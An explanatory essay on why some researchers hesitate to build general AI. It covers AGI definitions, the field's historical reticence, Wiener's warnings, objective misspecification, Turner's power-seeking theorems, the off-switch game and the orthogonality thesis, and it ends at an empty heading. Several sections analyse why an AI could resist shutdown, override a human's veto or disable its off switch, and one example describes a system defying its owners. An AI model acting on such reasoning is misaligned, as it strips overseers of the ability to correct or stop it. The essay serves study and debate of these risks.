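# Why some researchers are reluctant to build artificial general intelligence

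## What general AI is and what researchers mean by caution about it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most or all intellectual tasks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies are trying to build it. Some of the people best placed to contribute think that nobody should build it, that nobody should build it yet, or that the work should go more slowly. Many of them also believe the same technology could do a great deal of good.

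### The basic terms

An everyday picture of AGI is one assistant that can prepare a tax return and work out the cause of a rash, each as well as the professional its owner would otherwise pay. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Its lead over people in medicine, law and research would be like a pocket calculator's lead in arithmetic. The calculator example comes from Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a *Scientific American* article of September 2026 that distinguishes how broad a system's abilities are from how strong they are, which people often confuse. Calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, were general even though they could barely put an argument together.

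Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. If a user asks an assistant to clear a crowded inbox and it deletes the unread mail, that is a small failure of alignment. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off an AI system. A simple analogy is a cruise control that keeps accelerating while the driver brakes hard.

Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system as a tool. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), the field's main scientific society, gives the example of romance scams in which software changes the scammer's face during a live video call. The software does what its user wants, so aligning it more closely with the user would not help the victim. An agent is an AI system that acts over many steps towards a goal with little supervision. For example, an agent given a budget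 and a week in June can search for flights, compare hotels, book the trip and pay for it.

These definitions don't specify when a system becomes AGI, and researchers have no agreed test for it. OpenAI's 2018 charter uses an economic standard, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a psychological standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It splits general intelligence into ten domains and adapts human psychometric tests to each. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory among the worst gaps. A system can meet one standard and fail another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats this disagreement as worse than the immaturity of a young science, because rival parties know the term is contested and exploit this.

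The ambiguity became public in September 2026, when Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a threshold. It also includes Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system must work out the aims and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% through the standard interface and 99.9% through one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

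Researchers who have thought about AGI for decades disagree about whether existing systems qualify. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI arrived with the first language models. Ben Goertzel, whose book first popularized the term, finds that Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster. This disagreement is a practical problem for anyone who wants to stop short of AGI, because a promise to stop at a line is hard to keep, and harder to enforce, when people don't agree where that line is.

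### Four forms of reluctance

Researchers who are reluctant to build AGI may refuse the work, leave it, or choose another goal. A new PhD might turn down an offer from a frontier company, one that trains the most capable AI models of its time. An engineer might resign over what the next model could do. Another researcher might use the same skills to build a system that only reads mammograms.

Caution can also mean going ahead, but slowly or on conditions. This form is the hardest for outsiders to recognise, because the reluctant researchers keep working. Its advocates may want a halt, which stops development until developers meet some condition, or pacing, which limits the speed of development without stopping it. Even Altman (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief executive in *Our principles*, expresses a mild version. He expects periods in which the company must work with governments and other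 AGI developers to solve serious alignment, safety or societal problems "before proceeding further with our work". He names no threshold and doesn't say who would judge when a problem is solved, so the commitment has little force as it stands, but he does concede that some problems ought to be dealt with before further progress.

Caution about AGI differs from doubt that it is possible. The computer scientist Peter Kassan called the pursuit of human-level AI a "futile quest" and explained in *A.I. Gone Awry* why the problem was harder than anyone had anticipated. A milder doubt, that current methods are the wrong route, was widespread among the researchers AAAI surveyed for its 2025 report, according to Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*. Someone who thinks AGI is impossible may consider the effort wasteful but has no reason to fear its success.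 Researchers who are reluctant to build AGI assume that it can be built, perhaps soon. Doubt can even discourage caution by making precautions seem unnecessary.

### Why the choice is hard

Researchers who decline to build AGI may be giving up large benefits. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) lists faster scientific discovery and higher productivity among the prospects, and Altman writes of a future in which everyone can have an excellent life. In medicine, the hope is for new treatments and for expert diagnosis in places that have no specialist. The case for economic growth follows from OpenAI's definition of AGI, because if machines can do most economically valuable work, output depends less on the number of trained people. AI has already begun to contribute to scientific discovery. In September 2026, OpenAI presented a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about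 the equations of fluid flow. By the company's account, which AGI Society relays, an internal model more capable than Astra generated the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. A researcher who holds back such work may be delaying a catastrophe, but may also be delaying a cure for people who are ill now.

### A field that learned not to speculate

By 1960 Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel had all spoken or written about whether people would keep control of intelligent machines. Most AI researchers afterwards left the question alone, though they were still interested in building human-level intelligence. Brooks (2018), a roboticist, thinks that goal drew most people into the field for its first sixty years.

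The "AI Ethics and Safety" chapter of AAAI's March 2025 report offers a historical explanation for this caution. Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University and Stuart Russell of Berkeley chaired the chapter. The field had promised too much and gone through several "AI winters", when funding and confidence fell, and other computer scientists were often sceptical of it. Its members learned to be careful and to avoid speculating about the future. Before the recent successes of deep learning, even many machine-learning researchers avoided calling their own work "artificial intelligence" and stressed its statistical rigour instead.

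*The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a panel discussion held at AAAI's 1984 conference, just before one of these winters. Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which autonomous vehicles failed to roll, every startup went under and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects. He thought it unlikely. But the market for Lisp machines, computers specialised for AI programs, collapsed in 1987, and a large American military programme cancelled its new spending on AI in 1988, according to *AI winter*, a history of these slumps. Roger Schank, also of Yale, told the audience that a colleague had warned him ten years earlier that he was promising too much. He had replied that he could do it all in ten years, and he acknowledged on the panel that he had not done what he promised.

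At the same session, Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at *Science*, argued that the public's fears about AI were as strong as its hopes and that researchers should "get out in front of this Frankenstein issue". He was thinking mainly of lost jobs, surveillance and a sense of helplessness. He said AI researchers should care about the human effects of their work, just as physicists were expected to care about arms control and chemists about toxic waste. Schank, who spoke next, called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant" and turned to the danger that disappointed companies would turn the government against AI.

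While the researchers stayed silent about the long-term questions, others took them up, including philosophers such as Nick Bostrom. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s, people in the field regarded anyone who talked about building real thinking machines as "a nutcase". When AI came into wide use, concern about it split between a community focused on future machines more capable than people and another working on present harms such as unfair discrimination. Academics were somewhat more receptive to the second community. Some of its members distrusted talk of extinction because they suspected companies of using it to look important and to distract from harm the companies were already causing. Conitzer and Russell consider the split artificial and note that the two communities had long opposed lethal autonomous weapons together.

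The reticence had a sound motive, since inflated forecasts had hurt the field. But it was a rule for protecting credibility, and it gave no evidence about whether a given worry was mistaken.

### The AAAI panel of 2008 to 2009

In 2008, before deep learning changed the field's prospects, AAAI president Eric Horvitz of Microsoft convened the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists the two chairs and twenty-three other participants, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Tom Mitchell. AAAI asked them to consider the prospect that computers would reach "human-level" abilities or surpass human intelligence in various ways, and what disruption might follow. It also asked them to consider guidelines for research and policies that might constrain autonomous systems.

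The members worked in three groups, which covered long-term concerns and control, nearer-term problems, and ethics and law. After months of email and telephone calls, they met at Asilomar in California on 21 and 22 February 2009. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA, amid a moratorium on their own experiments. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, their interim report of that August, Horvitz and Selman (2009) welcomed the parallel with scientists taking responsibility. But they limited the comparison, because the biologists had faced a sudden new power, while AI had advanced gradually, at a pace its own researchers openly called somewhat disappointing.

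The panel reviewed earlier writing on an "intelligence explosion", the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 idea that computers might one day design computers more intelligent than themselves. Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" among the members about such an explosion, a coming "singularity" and large-scale loss of control. The group on long-term concerns also suggested telling the public how unlikely these outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable.

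The panel still wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", which suggests that they did not think the question was settled. The panel took misuse more seriously. Its members knew of no cases, but they could easily imagine malicious software that learned about its targets and acted in secret, and they urged work on defences before any evidence of such crimes appeared.

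In the interim report, Horvitz and Selman recorded that the panel found the radical outcomes unlikely, but they did not give the panel's reasoning. The closest they came was their remark about slow progress. Press coverage gave nearly the opposite impression. Ten days after panel members presented their deliberations at a conference in Pasadena, the *New York Times* ran the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man".

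In a later talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the 2009 panel had seen no great urgency and had found warnings from outside the field alarmist. Five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, chiefly because machine perception had begun to work. Seven of the panel's participants, including Horvitz and Selman, also served on the panel behind AAAI's 2025 report. Its ethics and safety chapter concludes that the field lacks the technical and regulatory means to address the risks.

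### AGI as a company's stated aim

Meanwhile, companies had adopted the goal that academics were wary of naming. Shane Legg, who proposed the term AGI for Goertzel's book in 2001, later co-founded DeepMind. OpenAI announced in its 2018 charter that it would try to "directly build safe and beneficial AGI", and Altman restated the mission in April 2026. At a press briefing on 3 September 2026, Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. When one of them asked whether this was a formal announcement, he replied, according to Huxiu's Chinese article *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), that the term no longer had a part in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a mission, or a spiritual idea.

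How close the agents of late 2026 come to that goal depends on the kind of work. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled human needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer with little knowledge of the project could finish in two hours. In METR's original data, time horizons doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, and some abilities were still growing exponentially. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the abilities that matter for AI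 research are getting harder to measure.

A 50% success rate is also a low standard for unsupervised work. Huxiu reported in September that Astra's horizon fell from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rose from 50% to 80%. Models' judgment is weaker still. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability and had its own researchers score them. According to Newsroom America, the researchers found none of the tests useful.

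## The argument that general AI would be hard to control

Developers have to give a machine an objective, and they may give it the wrong one. A capable machine would then have a reason to stop them from correcting the mistake, since it could not achieve its objective if they switched it off or rewrote its instructions. Neither problem requires the machine to be malicious. Writers had described the first problem by 1960, and researchers have since formalized the second mathematically.

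### Turing and Wiener

In a 1951 BBC radio talk, Alan Turing said that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" Even if people kept such machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", he thought that humans, as a species, should feel greatly humbled. He called the danger remote, though probably less than a thousand years off if it came at all. In another BBC talk that year, he said that machines would not die, that they could sharpen their wits on one another, and that people should at some stage expect them to take control, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

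It is debatable how far Turing meant this as a warning. In *Irony with a Point*, Gonçalves (2023) reads the talks as satire of intellectuals who guarded their own standing. On this reading, Turing thought the machines were a real possibility and hoped they would help spread power more widely, so his talks may not support the case for holding back. He also said little about why a machine cleverer than its makers would act against them.

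In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described how people could lose control of a machine. His first example was a program that IBM had developed to play checkers (draughts). It reviewed past games and adjusted the weight it gave to factors such as mobility and pieces gained. After ten to twenty hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener used the example to argue against the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course.

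Wiener allowed that people might eventually understand any machine, but he worried that they would understand it only after the damage was done, as when a car hits a wall before the driver can react to seeing it. An off switch is little use to someone who does not know when to press it. Wiener compared the situation to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work well but the patient cannot stand up because the muscles send back no signals about the body's position.

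A machine's speed does more harm when the machine is doing the wrong thing, and Wiener gives several examples of how that could happen. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt making bottles that can't be sold. A military machine learns from war games whose rules for victory do not match what the country wants, and it finds a policy that wins by those rules but destroys the nation. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener wrote that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better make certain that the goal they give it is "the purpose which we really desire".

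Wiener rejected what he called the naive assumption that the faster people rush to use new powers, the better. But he did not ask anyone to stop building such machines.

### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program at IBM, published a refutation in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote, in a passage that Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces with cuts. He argued that a machine has no will and, apart from the occasional malfunction, produces nothing that has not been put into it. In his view, any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified.

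This is a good answer to the idea that machines will come to resent their masters, which Wiener had invited by comparing them to the clever Greek slaves of dull Roman owners. But it does not address the bottle factory, where the owner asked for as many bottles as possible and got them from machinery that had no will. Samuel also seems to have conceded more than he noticed with his phrase about subsidiary intentions. A machine that works out its own intermediate steps may work out one that the programmer would have forbidden, and the later argument about control starts from that possibility.

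The two men were closer on who was to blame. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener described the danger as "essentially intellectual laziness" on the part of people who did not realise what machines could and could not do. Samuel (1981), in draft comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, accused Wiener's followers of "flaying the computer for man's failings". He called Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified" and pointed to the great good that computers had done. The two decades after their exchange supported his view of that period's computers, which did narrow jobs and which their operators could turn off without hurry.

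### Why objectives are hard to specify

King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and then found he could not eat. AI researchers use the story to illustrate objectives that people state sincerely but regret once they are met. Wiener made this point in a 1949 essay for the *New York Times*, whose editor rejected it. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, he predicted that machines would do what people ask rather than what they ought to ask.

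The objective given to an AI system can leave out things people care about, and optimisation makes the omission more harmful. Suppose a clinic has 480 minutes of doctors' time a day and scores a scheduling system on the number of patients seen. With fifteen-minute appointments the clinic sees 32 people, and with five-minute appointments it sees 96. Since the score leaves out the quality of care, the system can raise it by cutting appointments to the shortest length the software permits, and a more powerful system will find this solution more reliably than a weak one. If the manager imposes a minimum length, the system may then fill the day with easy cases. Each repair deals with a fault that somebody has noticed, but general AI would act in many settings where nobody had yet had the chance to notice the faults.

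*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) compares this to what economists call an incomplete contract. No employer can write down in advance what an employee should do in every circumstance, but in ordinary employment, common sense and shared custom fill the gaps.

Language models weaken part of this argument because they can infer much of what a user leaves out of a request. A model asked to "book me a cheap flight" does not usually book one to the wrong city. But developers still train these models by scoring some behaviour above other behaviour, and those scores can have the same gaps as the clinic's.

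Even so, most wrong objectives would be no more than a nuisance if people could always correct them. A manager who notices the problem at the clinic can switch off the scheduler. The argument for serious danger therefore depends on its second step.

### Why different goals call for the same means

Stephen Omohundro's paper "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) and Nick Bostrom's "The Superintelligent Will" (2012) are the usual sources for that step. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps with almost any other goal, and the simplest example is staying switched on. Stuart Russell illustrates this by saying that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A robot told to fetch coffee does better by avoiding whatever would stop it, even if it has no preference between existing and not existing.

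The same reasoning applies to getting more money or computing power, which helps with most tasks, and to keeping the present goal. A coffee robot that somebody reprograms to make tea will deliver less coffee, which is a loss by the standard of its current goal. Bostrom claims that such means are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many different intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, imagined a machine that turns the planet and everyone on it into computing equipment in order to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. The story also depends on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

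Other researchers, including Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, suspect that these worries come from treating machines as if they were people. They argue that humans fear death because of evolution, and that nobody needs to build that fear into a robot. Yampolskiy (2021) lists this objection in *AI Risk Skepticism*, under the heading that drives for self-preservation "don't just appear" and have to be programmed in. Omohundro's argument answers the objection by deriving self-preservation from the task, without assuming any instinct. A program that adds two numbers finishes before its survival could become an issue, but survival is a real issue for an agent that spends a month negotiating contracts. Even then, the informal argument does not establish how many goals favour resisting shutdown, or by how much.

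### A theorem about shutdown

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) tries to replace the intuition with a proof. It uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects a reward that depends on its current state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible reward.

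A small example shows how the theorem works. A machine must choose between two branches. One leads to shutdown, an end state it can never leave. The other keeps it running and lets it choose one of three other end states, which are also permanent. Each of the four end states has a reward drawn independently at random from the same range of numbers. Over a long enough run, only the end state's reward matters, so the best policy is to head for the end state with the highest reward. Each of the four is equally likely to have it, and three are on the branch where the machine stays on, so the best policy avoids shutdown three times in four. If that branch led to 99 end states, the best policy would avoid shutdown 99 times in a hundred.

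This result can be shown by counting, without assuming that rewards are random. Any four unequal rewards, say 9, 5, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Six of these give the 9 to shutdown, and the other eighteen give it to another end state. The general proof also rearranges rewards. Whenever a set of rewards makes shutdown best, swapping the shutdown reward with that of another end state gives a set that makes staying on best. Turner and colleagues say that a result holds for "most" reward functions when at least as many of these rearrangements favour it as oppose it.

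They also give power a definition. The power of a state is the average, over a range of possible goals, of how well the agent could do from there. In symbols,

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where V* is the best total reward available from state s, R(s) is the reward for already being there, and E is the average over goals. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. If rewards fall evenly between 0 and 1 and γ is close to 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, which is the average of a single draw. The junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. In this sense a machine that avoids shutdown is seeking power, though it may do nothing more sinister than keep its options open.

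Acting optimally does not by definition mean seeking power. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which one route leads to a place with a power of 3/4 and another to a place with a power of 2/3. The more powerful place is a detour for most goals, so the best policy goes there for only one goal in three.

Their larger example is Pac-Man with arbitrary rewards instead of the usual scoring. If a ghost is about to catch the player on the left, going left leads to a single "game over" screen, while the other directions keep thousands of states within reach where the player could stay. For most reward functions, the best long-run policy does not go left, even though most of those functions don't resemble the original score.

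The tendency to avoid shutdown comes from the long-term planning that makes an agent useful for large jobs. In the four-state example, if a machine's reward depended only on the next state, and the junction had a random reward of its own, shutdown would be the best choice half the time.

### The objection that goals are not random

Developers choose reward functions deliberately. In the four-state example, a developer who wants a machine that accepts shutdown can put the 9 on shutdown, and the eighteen unfavourable arrangements then do not affect the outcome. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function and that some arrangements are more likely than others in practice, but they argue that it may still be hard to find an arrangement that does not reward harmful power-seeking.

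That reply depends on objectives being difficult to specify, so the two halves of the argument succeed or fail together. If developers can give a system the goals they intend, the number of other goals it could have had has little relevance. If they can't, the number has some relevance, but their errors still won't be random. A failed attempt at a helpful assistant will probably resemble a helpful assistant in most respects.

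The three-in-four figure also depends on how the outcomes are divided. If the description distinguishes between a machine that is off with its task complete, off with the task half done, and off with nothing begun, there are three end states with the machine off and three with it on, and the odds fall to even. A defender of the theorem can answer that a running machine can usually still be shut down later, while a machine that is off cannot restart itself, so staying on leaves more outcomes open. But this mainly supports delaying shutdown, and people do not fear a machine that finishes its work and then shuts down quietly.

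In "Instrumental Divergence" (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent machine's basic desires are random, and uses decision theory to work out what would follow. He finds that the machine would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its existing desires, and offer more choices later. He finds no general bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default result of building superintelligence.

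Gallow and Turner's group agree more than the title of Gallow's paper suggests. Both find that random goals favour keeping options open, but they disagree about how much that finding shows. An agent could prefer to keep its options open without planning to take control from people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why power-seeking policies disempower anyone else.

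*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the theorem to agents that are not optimal. It is enough that changing some parameter, such as the reward function, can redirect the agent from one outcome to another. The result covers any procedure whose choices depend on the expected utility of outcomes. In the four-state machine, for example, an agent that always headed for the end state with the lowest reward would also avoid shutdown three times in four, because the lowest reward is as likely as the highest to fall on any given state. The extension answers the objection that real systems are imperfect optimisers, but not the objection about random goals, because it still counts how many parameter settings lead to power-seeking without establishing which settings developers will choose.

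### The off-switch game

If a machine resists shutdown because of its objective, a better kind of objective might remove that resistance. In an early attempt in 2015, Nate Soares and others looked for a way to amend a machine's goal so that it would accept being switched off but otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result was a machine that was indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

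Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead analyzed a game in which a robot aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action and can take it at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of 4 (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20), and switching off has a value of 0. If the human can tell a good action from a bad one, deferring has an expected value of 8 (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0), because the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one. The robot gains 4 over acting at once by leaving its switch alone, which is the expected harm that the human prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always judges correctly,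 deferring is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

The robot's uncertainty about the action's value gives it a reason to defer to the human. If it is sure that the action is worth +10, acting and deferring both yield 10, so it gains nothing by waiting. Even the slightest chance of human error then makes bypassing the human the better choice.

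Human error can also be put into the example. Let the human make the wrong call with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is now worth 8 × (1 − e) − 4 × e, or 8 − 12e, which beats the 4 from acting only while e is below one third. A human who decides by tossing a coin reduces the value of deferring to 2, and the robot does better to act. The tolerance for error shrinks quickly as the robot becomes more confident:

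| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Human error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

The confidence in the first column is the robot's own estimate, which may be wrong. A robot that is 99% sure when the evidence warrants only 80% will override a person who errs one time in twenty, even though keeping that person's veto would have raised the expected value from 4 to 7.4.

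A robot is sometimes right to override a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. Their model assumes that people err mostly when little is at stake, rather than at a fixed rate, and that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game without either assumption, for any beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

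A robot made very unsure of everything might be safer, but it would make poor proposals because it would doubt its evidence more than it should. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more as the number of possible actions grew. They infer that incentives for human oversight are likely to be harder to create as the machine's decisions become more complex, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to apply the method to general AI.

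The game also consists of a single decision, and the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. If the robot had another source, according to the paper, it might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. As a robot learns more about people's preferences over time, it becomes more certain of them and has less incentive to defer. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers the case in which the human and the machine observe different things. Even a perfectly rational human can then switch the machine off because they haven't seen something it has, so the machine sometimes does best to avoid shutdown.

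Wiener's point about speed applies here, because a person who cannot follow what a fast and complicated machine is doing will make more mistakes about when to stop it, however sensible that person is. Greater capability could therefore raise both the human error rate and the machine's confidence, and the table shows that both changes reduce the machine's incentive to let a person switch it off.

### From theory to trained systems

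Contrary to a common reassurance, a machine can have a reason to resist shutdown even if nobody programmed it to resist and it is working exactly as designed. Turner's theorem and the off-switch game both describe such machines. The off-switch game also identifies conditions under which the reason disappears, so the theory does not support the stronger claim that control is impossible.

Turner and colleagues' results do not establish how often the danger would arise in practice. They state that the results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent AI would seek power. Their theorem assumes an agent that sees the whole state of its world and has found the best possible policy, but they note that many real tasks hide part of the state and that learned policies are rarely optimal.

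An appendix to the paper gives an example of how much a robot's power can depend on what it is able to learn. The robot can go left, where half the actions lead to one end state and half to another. Or it can go right, where there are three end states, but two of them can each be reached by only one action among an astronomically large number. In theory, going right gives the robot more power. But a robot that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find those two actions, so in practice it has more power on the left. Likewise, what a trained system would gain by staying switched on depends on what it has learned to do.

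*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts that learned policies will tend to seek power for most settings of the reward function they were trained on, "insofar as" they optimise that function. Whether they optimise it depends on the training process. A system may instead learn habits that earned reward during training without consistently pursuing any single goal, or it may pursue a goal that nobody intended.

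Estimating the probability that a trained system would resist shutdown would require knowing which goals training tends to produce, how steadily the system pursues them over a long task, and whether its plans extend to the point when someone tries to stop it. Tests on actual models can supply some of this information, but theory cannot. In the four-state example, anyone can list the 24 arrangements and count the 18 that favour staying on, but nobody can yet make such a list for a system that a company has trained.

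## The argument that its thinking would be alien to us

Some researchers are reluctant to build general AI because they expect the way people predict one another to fail on a machine. Nobody can list all the goals a colleague might have, but people can predict a colleague fairly well by imagining what they would do in that person's place. This works because all humans have much the same kind of brain.

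Calling a machine alien can mean that its goals are unlike any human's, that it reasons in ways no human does, or that its behaviour looks so familiar that nobody notices either difference. Each claim needs separate evidence. A machine might reason in a bizarre way and still do exactly what its owner intends, and a machine with an ordinary human desire for power would be dangerous without being alien.

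### The space of possible minds

The philosopher Aaron Sloman published "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" in 1984. According to *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014), Sloman thought there were many kinds of mind, with no smooth scale connecting them and no single boundary between minds and everything else. *The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan, 2018) includes among possible minds those of extraterrestrials, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every kind of AI that people might build.

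Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, used the idea as a warning in his 2008 essay *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*. On his map of possible minds, all humans fit into a tiny dot, because members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ much. Two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. He counts about two to the power of a trillion possible minds whose designs fit into a trillion bits. A claim that all of them have some property therefore has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one does has that many chances to be true.

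The counting argument shows that very strange minds are possible, but not that anyone will build one. Companies don't choose designs or reward functions at random. Yudkowsky himself advised against saying either that all minds do something or that none do. That advice counts equally against the claim that any AI would be alien and the claim that any AI would be kind.

### The orthogonality thesis

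*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) applied the same idea to goals. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but their brains were nearly identical. An alien would have evolved, so it might care about food, injury or its offspring, but an AI need not care about any of these. Its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, and Bostrom thought such a machine would be easier to build than one with human values.

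Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal. The name comes from picturing the two as perpendicular axes on a graph. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid, and could rewrite itself, would not remain intelligent for long.

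*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes the orthogonality thesis to mean that training a system to be very capable does not guarantee that it will value human welfare or dislike power. The thesis removes a reason for confidence about a system's goals but does not predict what they will be. Bostrom also notes that it does not imply that any particular goal would be easy to give a system.

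### Whether intelligence brings moral insight

The thesis would be much less worrying if very intelligent machines came to see what is right and acted on it. *Against Coercion* (2026) considers the possibility that moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are. If so, a capable machine might discover them as it discovers theorems, and there would be a decent chance that it would share moral values with people.

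David Hume thought that belief cannot move anyone to act without a desire. On his view, a machine could know that cruelty is wrong and be unmoved, like someone who knows the rules of chess and has no wish to play. Stuart Armstrong's *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* compares the orthogonality thesis to Hume's position, but notes that the thesis is narrower, because it concerns intelligence and final goals rather than reason and morality.

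Bostrom argues that the thesis can hold even if Hume was wrong. A strong enough desire could override a moral belief, or a machine could be extremely intelligent without acquiring the belief. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational, but the man could still be excellent at getting what he wants, for example by scheduling all his dental work for Tuesdays.

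Some of the strength of this reply comes from Bostrom's definition of intelligence. Someone who thinks real understanding includes responding to moral reasons can object that the definition leaves out the important part. But people worried about a powerful planner need to know what it will do, whether or not it deserves to be called intelligent.

Even a machine with moral insight might not reassure these researchers. *Against Coercion* points out that such a machine would follow the moral truth regardless of what its designers wanted. If killing animals for food were wrong, a meat company's scheduling system might work this out and stop booking deliveries to the slaughterhouse. The system would be acting more ethically than its owners, but they would have lost control of it.

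*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) uses biology to argue against the thesis. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved to keep organisms alive, so what an animal learns depends on what it needs, and its intelligence comes with values. This is a good argument about evolved intelligence, but Bostrom gave his visitor from space familiar motives for the same reason, that it had evolved. The argument applies to AI only if training on human writing passes on the values that humans evolved.

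*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites some evidence that language models consistently understand morality well, and so are much less likely to exploit a badly worded instruction. This is a better objection than moral realism to the story of a machine that follows instructions too literally, because it doesn't depend on an unsettled question in philosophy. But a con artist also understands morality well, so this evidence doesn't show what a system's goals are.

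### Digital minds can pool what they learn

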